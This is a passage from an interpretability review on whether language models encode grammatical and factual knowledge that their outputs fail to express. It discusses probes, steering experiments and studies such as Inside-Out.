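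A few researchers have intervened on parses directly. In a 2021 study described by Agarwal and colleagues, Tucker, Qian and Levy used syntactic probes to alter models' hidden states. This sometimes changed the models' behaviour in predictable ways, but not consistently across models or probes.

The evidence for subject number is better. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao and Linzen, 2023) shows that changing BERT's encoding of number predictably changes how accurately it conjugates verbs. Where to intervene depends on the layer, because the encoding is at the subject in the first layer, spread over several positions in the middle layers, and at the verb in the last layer. Editing only one position in a middle layer could leave enough information elsewhere for the model to conjugate the verb correctly.

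### Pushing hidden states in a chosen direction

Steering adds a vector to a hidden state rather than removing information from it. If a model uses a direction to represent the past tense, shifting its hidden states in that direction should make it produce more past-tense verbs.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (a paper that also circulated as *Echoes of BERT*), probed 25 models for inflectional features, such as whether a noun is plural or a verb is in the past tense. Linear probes were usually at least 90% accurate in every layer. To steer a word towards a category, the researchers took the average hidden state of words in that category and subtracted a multiple of the average for the other categories:

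s(past) = μ(past) − λ × average of the other μ's

They added the result to the hidden states of 1,000 words. In most models and layers, more than 95% of the predictions changed. But the predictions came from a trained classifier, not the language model. Adding the average past-tense state to a word makes its hidden state more like that of a past-tense word, so it isn't surprising that a classifier trained to recognise such words changes its predictions. The experiment shows that the encoding is easy to alter, but not whether the model uses it.

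Even by this measure, steering did not always change a feature that a probe could read. In the Qwen2.5 models, steering about a tenth of the way through the network changed only 60% to 70% of the classifier's predictions. Li and Subramani link such drops to layers where very few dimensions account for most of the variation in the hidden states, although probe accuracy remains high in those layers.

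*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports separate directions for tense (*walks*, *walked*) and aspect (*walks*, *is walking*), and steering along them changed the grammar of the text the models wrote. How well steering worked depended on the model, the task, and where and how strongly the researchers applied it, and it could have side effects. The models therefore both encode and use some inflectional features, at least when researchers choose the intervention well.

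Steering worked much less well in Pythia, where Xun found a clear effect in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model size and checkpoint. Four of the five were within the first 2,000 steps, and in those, pushing towards the right answer made it less likely. The fifth was a small improvement in the 12-billion-parameter model at step 8,000, which had vanished by step 16,000. At the threshold Xun used, chance would produce about two such effects in 48, so these five may not mean much.

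The largest effect shifted the gap between the right answer's score and its closest rival's by 0.016, which changes the odds between them by less than 2%. In the two largest models, random pushes typically had bigger effects, so the experiment could not have detected one this small. It does rule out a strong effect from this kind of push.

Xun tried only this simple push, although making it stronger didn't help. The tasks used fixed templates with a designated answer and tested things such as resistance to distracting cues and to the model's prior expectations, so they were only partly linguistic. A repetition with OLMo-2 gave similar but weaker results and covered only two model sizes. It counted as a weak replication under the rules Xun had set in advance.

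During training, the variation in the hidden states along the probe's direction grew up to 57-fold, while the effect of pushing the states along that direction stayed close to zero. Xun concludes that the models increasingly encode the answer and increasingly ignore it. But the 12-billion-parameter model's own scores also became much better at distinguishing right answers (AUC rose from 0.52 to 0.91). Information about the answer must therefore have been reaching the output, perhaps through parts of the hidden states other than the probe's direction.

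### Why a direction can be good for reading and bad for writing

Training a probe rewards it for predicting the label, and nothing in that training depends on how the rest of the model uses the hidden state. The best direction for reading a property can therefore differ from the one that affects the output. If the output score is w · h, then adding λθ to the hidden state changes it by

λ (w · θ)

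If the probe's direction θ is perpendicular to the output's direction w, this is zero however hard the researcher pushes.

That can happen even when the output depends on the property. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, and the second is 0. Something unrelated, such as how common the noun is, then adds the same small amount to both. If it adds 0.3, a plural subject gives (1.3, 0.3) and a singular one gives (−0.7, 0.3). A probe can subtract the second number from the first, which cancels the added amount and recovers exactly 1 or −1. Suppose also that the model adds the two numbers to produce its output, and chooses a plural verb if the total is positive.

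| Hidden state | Probe (first minus second) | Output (first plus second) |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subject: (−0.7, 0.3) | −1, singular | −0.4, singular verb |
| Same state plus the probe's direction (1, −1): (0.3, −0.7) | 1, plural | −0.4, singular verb |
| Same state plus the average difference between plural and singular (2, 0): (1.3, 0.3) | 1, plural | 1.6, plural verb |

Shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction completely changes the probe's answer but does not affect the model's choice of verb. The model does use grammatical number, and a different shift changes the verb. Judging the first shift by the probe's answer would therefore wrongly count it as a success, while judging it by the verb would wrongly suggest that the model ignores number.

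The example also helps explain why amnesic probing removes directions repeatedly. Removing the probe's direction once turns the singular state into (−0.2, −0.2), and the output is still −0.4. A second probe could still recover the subject's number from what remains. Removing the second probe's direction too erases the number, but also everything else in this small hidden state. The same trade-off arises on a larger scale in real models. For example, Elazar and colleagues removed all of BERT's hidden state along with its dependency labels.

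Li and Subramani steered with differences between averages, as in the last row of the table, while Xun steered along the probe's own direction. They also measured different outcomes, so their results don't contradict each other. Neither study tested the trees that structural probes recover.

To test whether a model uses one of those trees, a researcher could edit its hidden states for *The keys to the cabinet*, before it predicts the verb, so that the probe's distances put *cabinet* in the subject's place. If the model uses the tree, it should switch from *rust* to *rusts*. If the prediction didn't change, the researcher would still have to try other directions, layers and positions before concluding that the model doesn't use the tree.

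## Whether some knowledge never reaches the output

Davis and van Schijndel remark in their work on Spanish and Italian that "some linguistic knowledge may never surface in model behavior". They add that the point needs further work, and they don't explain what they mean by *never*. The word could mean three things, and each needs different evidence.

| What *never* could mean | What would disprove it |
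|---|---|
| The knowledge doesn't show in the test that researchers used | Another test of the same model |
| It doesn't show under any prompt or in any number of samples | A prompt or a way of sampling that brings it out |
| It doesn't show even after researchers alter the model | Fine-tuning or an edit to the hidden states that brings it out without teaching it |

Tests often miss knowledge that another test would find. For example, GPT-2 XL showed implicit causality in its pronouns but not reliably in its relative clauses. Knowledge is permanently hidden if it doesn't show even after researchers alter the model, and Davis and van Schijndel's experiments contain no example of this. Any knowledge that fine-tuning brought out in the Italian models was not permanently hidden. RuPERTa showed no bias before or after fine-tuning, but Davis and van Schijndel concluded that it lacked the knowledge.

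The closest direct evidence on whether some knowledge stays hidden from every prompt concerns facts, such as which company makes a particular bus.

### Ranking an answer without giving it

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether language models encode more facts than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Take a question, some correct answers, some plausible wrong ones, and any method of scoring an answer. Then

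K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs)

If K is 1, the method ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The researchers call this full knowledge. The definition also averages K over different wordings of the question, but the researchers used one wording per question to save computing time.

External scoring methods may use only the model's output probabilities. The researchers tried three. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer, and the second was that probability adjusted for length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct (A) or incorrect (B), and compared the probabilities of the two letters. Internal methods may also use hidden states. For this, the researchers used a linear probe that estimated from the hidden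 state whether an answer was correct.

By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method gives a clearly higher K than every external one. One good internal probe is enough, but its K must be clearly higher than that of every possible way of using the output, including ones nobody has tried.

The paper's example is the question *Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?* The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. These are the scores for Gemma 2 9B:

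| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and only the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. But its highest score, for *Volvo Buses*, is 0.465, so it does not rate even that answer as more likely right than wrong. Both correct answers also share the word *Volvo* with the question, so a method that only looked for shared words would have ranked these answers perfectly too.

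The full study covered chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. For every question, the researchers took the answer the model reached by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 1,000 more at temperature 1, in proportion to the model's probabilities. Another language model judged which answers were correct. If the dataset's answer was missing from the samples, as it was for 64% of the questions on average, the researchers added it.

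The probe had a higher K than all three external methods for every model and question type. On average, its K was 40% higher in relative terms than that of the best external method (for example, 0.70 compared with 0.50). The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well for Llama.

The practical gain was smaller. The models' first-choice answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%. Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one point from the probe, so a method can rank pairs much better without finding many more right answers.

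### What a thousand misses show

For 56% of the questions, none of the sampled answers was correct. In some of these cases, amounting to 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the added correct answer above every wrong one. Counting only cases where the model gave the added answer a probability below 1% lowers the share to 7.2%, or about 120 questions per model.

It's possible to work out how rare the correct answers must be. If each sample has a chance *p* of being correct, the chance of 1,000 misses in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when

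*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

If an answer never appears in 1,000 samples, its chance of appearing in any one sample is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. This bound applies to a single question with the same prompt and temperature, and across 120 questions a few answers could exceed it. An answer with a 0.1% chance would be missing from 1,000 samples 37% of the time, but would almost certainly appear in 10,000.

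A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so any answer will turn up with enough samples, unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. Wrong answers will turn up too, so producing the correct one doesn't by itself show knowledge. Knowledge depends on whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than comparable wrong ones, which it may do even if many samples all miss that answer. For example, if a question about someone's spouse has a million possible answers and a model gives the right name a probability of 0.1%, that is a thousand times the chance of a blind guess. Even so, 1,000 samples would often miss it.

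The probe also ranked these answers first, which is unlikely to be luck. With 50 distinct wrong answers per question, for example, a random ranking would put the correct one first about 2% of the time, or in about 1% of all questions. A more serious worry is that the added answer could stand out for reasons other than being true. The probe's positive training examples matched the dataset's wording exactly, while its negative examples were wrong answers sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wordings more likely. The probe could therefore have learned partly to recognize the wording of dataset answers, and at test time the researchers added a dataset answer to a list of the model's own attempts. Testing a classifier given only the text of each question and answer would show how much this matters.

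The prompt also matters because it required the answer "with no text around it", so the models couldn't work towards it in writing. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) later compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with their written reasoning switched on and off, sampling up to 100 answers to each question. The questions included the same four types as before. Reasoning consistently raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it, although most of the questions needed no reasoning in the usual sense.

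Part of the benefit came from having more tokens to compute with. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with *Let me think.* repeated many times, its accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other.

The study shows that an answer can be very rare under one prompt and much more common under another. It used different models from those in *Inside-Out*, so it doesn't show that reasoning would have brought out the 7.2%. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even reasoning models recall facts better when told to think step by step than they do by default.

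A model that reasons may also derive a fact it never stored. Given a question about a band that played early gigs at a Manchester club, it might start from where the band formed and work towards the answer. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish recall from derivation. Reasoning that aids recall should help only with facts the model encodes, whereas derivation should also help with facts it doesn't. The paper concludes that reasoning mainly aids recall. The repeated *Let me think.* also supports this conclusion, since it contains no facts to derive an answer from, although the model could still combine facts in its hidden states.

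### Better measurements of the output

*Inside-Out* tried three ways of measuring knowledge from a model's output. A study that uses only one weak method can overestimate the gap between what the model encodes and what its output shows.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates correct answers from wrong ones. They took 50 multiple-choice questions and had the model read each question followed by one answer at a time. For each question, they subtracted the average hidden state of the wrong answers from that of the correct one:

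d = h(question, correct answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer)

They averaged these differences over the 50 questions. To answer a new question, they chose the answer whose hidden state pointed furthest in the direction of this average. For comparison, they also used what is often called cloze scoring, choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability per token after the question, without showing it the other options. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of four-option school science questions.

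| Model | Cloze scoring | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 44% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 59% |

Armstrong and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden states contain more information about correctness than the output uses. But cloze scoring is a weak way to ask a multiple-choice question. For instance, it penalises a correct answer for unusual wording, much as string probability penalises a grammatical sentence for rare words.

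A stronger test would show the model all the options together, each labeled with a letter, and compare the probabilities it gives the letters. If the model then chose as well as the direction does, it could express the apparently hidden knowledge when asked differently. *Inside-Out* is better evidence on this point because it included P(True), which did better than the other two output scores in every comparison. But the model also sees only one answer at a time with P(True).

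The direction's largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Accuracy was 72% to 81% with a direction fitted to TruthfulQA questions, compared with 29% to 40% for cloze scoring. However, for the three smallest models, a direction fitted to science questions beat cloze scoring on TruthfulQA by only 5 to 13 points. Most of the gain thus depended on fitting the direction to TruthfulQA's own answers, and it could partly reflect a style that the correct answers share.

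The direction also failed when a model wrote the answers itself. On trivia questions, using the direction to pick one of five written answers gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's first choice and 46.7% for a perfect pick. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to format, since the direction came from short answers and the model wrote longer ones. If so, the direction depends on an answer's format as well as its truth.

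The model computes its answer from its last hidden state, so that state contains at least as much information as the output, and an ideal probe on it would do at least as well as any output score. If a better output score outperformed the direction in the hidden states, that would weaken the case for hidden knowledge but not rule it out.

*Inside-Out* finds that models almost never produce some answers that a probe ranks first. Multiple-choice questions can't test this finding because they include the right answer among the options. A model could choose *Volvo Buses* from a list every time and still never write it when no options are given.

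### When the model always says yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a much simpler cause for one apparent gap. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small chat model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from the premises, which it did in half of them. The model answered *yes* every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on the model's hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96 when tested on kinds of proof absent from the probe's training data.

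But the difference between the model's scores for *yes* and *no* also separated valid from invalid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89. The score for *yes* was always higher, but by more when the conclusion was valid. Accuracy rose to 81% when the researchers moved the threshold to a value chosen using other kinds of proof. Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the score difference shrank to 0.008.

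Agreement could work the same way, as in the two-number example for Pythia, where *are* always scored higher, but by a wider margin after plural subjects. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three situations, shown for this example in the table.

| Does a probe recover the subject's number? | Does the score difference depend on it? | Their term | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, but the same verb always wins | miscalibrated | a new threshold or some examples |
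| Yes | No | concealed | access to the hidden states |
| No | No | absent | nothing |

Counting only the model's choices of verb can't distinguish these cases. Only the concealed case might involve knowledge that no prompt would bring out, and even there a different prompt might make the score difference depend on grammatical number.

Other comparisons suggest that hidden states often add only a little once researchers make good use of the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding hidden states to a detector raised its AUC by between 0.002 and 0.060. The gain was reliable in all four experiments but tiny in two, where the output alone was already close to the maximum. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found gains of at most three percentage points, which were within the noise. The paper attributes this to correctness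 being a relation between an answer and the world, which a model need not represent.

The best evidence that some knowledge never reaches the output comes from estimates of economic statistics. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states and a few dozen known values often estimated these statistics better than the language model's written answers did. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and for a reasoning model. It also held when the linear model was trained only on other statistics, which makes it less likely that the labels taught it the answers. But the comparison was with written answers, and the output probabilities behind them might contain some of the same information.

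A poor output score can create a gap by itself. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (2026) found that a standard program for computing P(True) reads the probability of *True* at a point where the models write something else. For Qwen3-4B, its scores ranked correct answers below wrong ones more often than not. *Inside-Out* avoided this mistake by asking for the letters A and B and comparing only those two.

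Probes have their own problems. Villuri and colleagues found that when models write free answers, ten simple features of the answer's text predicted correctness at least as well as hidden-state probes did. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, and that some false answers produce much the same hidden states as true ones. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus* (2026), found that a model's own hidden states predict whether it will answer a question correctly only about as well as another model's hidden states do. They suspect the reason is that models tend to get the same questions right, which could mask a real difference between the two sets of hidden states. Question difficulty can't explain the rankings in *Inside-Out*, because K only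 compares answers to the same question.

### From facts to grammar

Knowledge of a grammar rule is harder to hide than knowledge of a fact, because a rule shows up as a preference between forms, such as *is* and *are*, rather than as a single answer. When a model is asked who makes the B58, the correct company is one of many it might name. But after *The keys to the cabinet*, a researcher already knows which two words to compare and can read their probabilities directly, however small, without waiting for either word to appear in a sample.

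A rule also applies to any number of sentences, so a researcher can detect a very weak preference by averaging. Suppose, with invented figures, that making the subject plural raises the log ratio of *are* to *is* by an average of only 0.1, with a standard deviation of 2 across sentence pairs. This changes the odds by about 10% and would rarely change which verb wins. But over 10,000 pairs the standard error is 2/√10,000 = 0.02, so the average effect would be five times its standard error and easy to detect. A researcher can't average over many sentences in this way to test a single fact, although they can rephrase the question.

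Grammatical knowledge can still be absent from a model's output, like the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples. A model might never write *whom* in its own text, yet give *to whom* a higher probability than *to who*. Testing the model on a minimal pair would reveal this preference, which its text alone would not show.

A rule is missing from the output altogether only if it has no detectable effect on the relative probability of the correct and incorrect forms, over many sentences and under every prompt. A model that avoids the correct form, or usually chooses the wrong one, doesn't necessarily meet that condition. *Inside-Out* doesn't show that it is met even for facts, and the rare answers it reports give little reason to expect it for grammar.

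### Can anyone show that knowledge is permanently hidden?

Even if permanently hidden knowledge exists, it may be impossible to demonstrate. The argument for this goes as follows.

1. To show that a model has permanently hidden knowledge of a rule, a researcher needs evidence that the model has the knowledge and evidence that nothing brings it out.
2. If a prompt, fine-tuning or an edit to the hidden states brings the knowledge out, it was not permanently hidden.
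3. If nothing brings it out, a probe is the only evidence that the model has it.
4. A probe by itself can't distinguish knowledge from information that the model doesn't use.
5. Therefore, no experiment can show that a model has permanently hidden knowledge.

The second premise needs a limit on what researchers may do to the model. Without one, they could bring out anything that a probe can read. If a probe's score θ · h is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones, they could simply add it to the model's score for *are*:

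new score(*are*) = score(*are*) + c (θ · h)

With a large enough c, the model would choose the right verb nearly every time. But the researchers would have supplied the connection themselves, so the result would not show what the model knew before. Whether knowledge is permanently hidden therefore depends on which changes count as revealing it. Fine-tuning on sentences that contain no evidence about the rule seems fair, but training on the rule itself does not, because it could teach the model the rule.

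The fourth premise is sound. For example, probes could read phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, but removing them there hardly affected its predictions. Gekhman and colleagues compare answers that a model never produced in sampling to a word on the tip of a person's tongue. We say that people in this state know the word partly because they usually recall it later, or recognise it when someone else says it. If they never did either, we would have much less reason to believe that they knew it.

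The third premise is the easiest to attack. Removing information can show that a model uses it even if the model never follows the rule. Suppose a plural subject adds 1 to the log ratio of *are* to *is*, a singular subject subtracts 1, and a stronger process always subtracts 5. The totals are −4 and −6, so *is* is more likely in both cases. If a researcher removes the information about the subject's number, both totals become −5. The model never produced the right plural verb, but its predictions changed in the way that knowledge of agreement would explain.

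This reply works against someone who considers only which verb is more probable, but it doesn't show that some knowledge never reaches the output. In the example, comparing the probabilities shows that the odds of *are* are already more than seven times higher after plural subjects than after singular ones. More generally, if removing information changes the output, the information was already affecting it, so a test that shows the model uses the information also shows that the output expresses it at least partly.

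A better reply appeals to the model's history. A researcher could take a model that reliably follows the agreement rule and damage one of its last layers so that the subject's number no longer affects the verb, whatever the prompt. The earlier layers would still compute the same hidden states, which led to correct verbs before the damage. That history is evidence, beyond any probe result, that the model still encodes what it needs for agreement. Training could have a similar effect by accident, and checkpoints would show whether a model once used an encoding that it no longer uses.

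That seems a good reason to accept that knowledge can be hidden from every prompt. But the knowledge isn't permanently hidden, because repairing the damaged layer would bring the rule back. To show that knowledge is permanently hidden, someone would have to rule out such repairs and every other permitted change. No finite number of failed attempts can do that, although many failures with well-chosen methods would make the claim more plausible.

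In *Located but Not Releasable*, Xun (2026) tested a small model with 25.7 million parameters, trained to work out cause and effect from data. In some problems, two quantities were correlated in a misleading way, and the model's answers followed the correlation even though a probe could read the causal structure from its hidden states. Xun replaced the hidden states at the positions of the data with states from a matching run in which the model was not misled. In the 48 of 608 problems that qualified for the test, this restored 89% of the desired change in behaviour. But the replacement states came from outside the original run, so they could have supplied the better answer instead of releasing knowledge the model already had.

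Xun then tried adding a direction computed from the problem itself. To measure the result, Xun fitted a line through the model's answers:

predicted effect = *a* × true effect + *b*

A perfect model would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. The intercept *b*, which reflects the pull of the misleading correlation, fell from 0.382 to 0.264, still well above the target of 0.08. Xun describes this as a limited release. However, the slope *a* also fell by about 31%, from 0.824 to 0.572. With a push of half the strength, both fell by about 18%. Scaling down all the model's answers would have the same effect, so even the partial release is doubtful. Xun tested only pushes of this kind, at one place in the network, and never changed the model's parameters. Fine-tuning might have done better.
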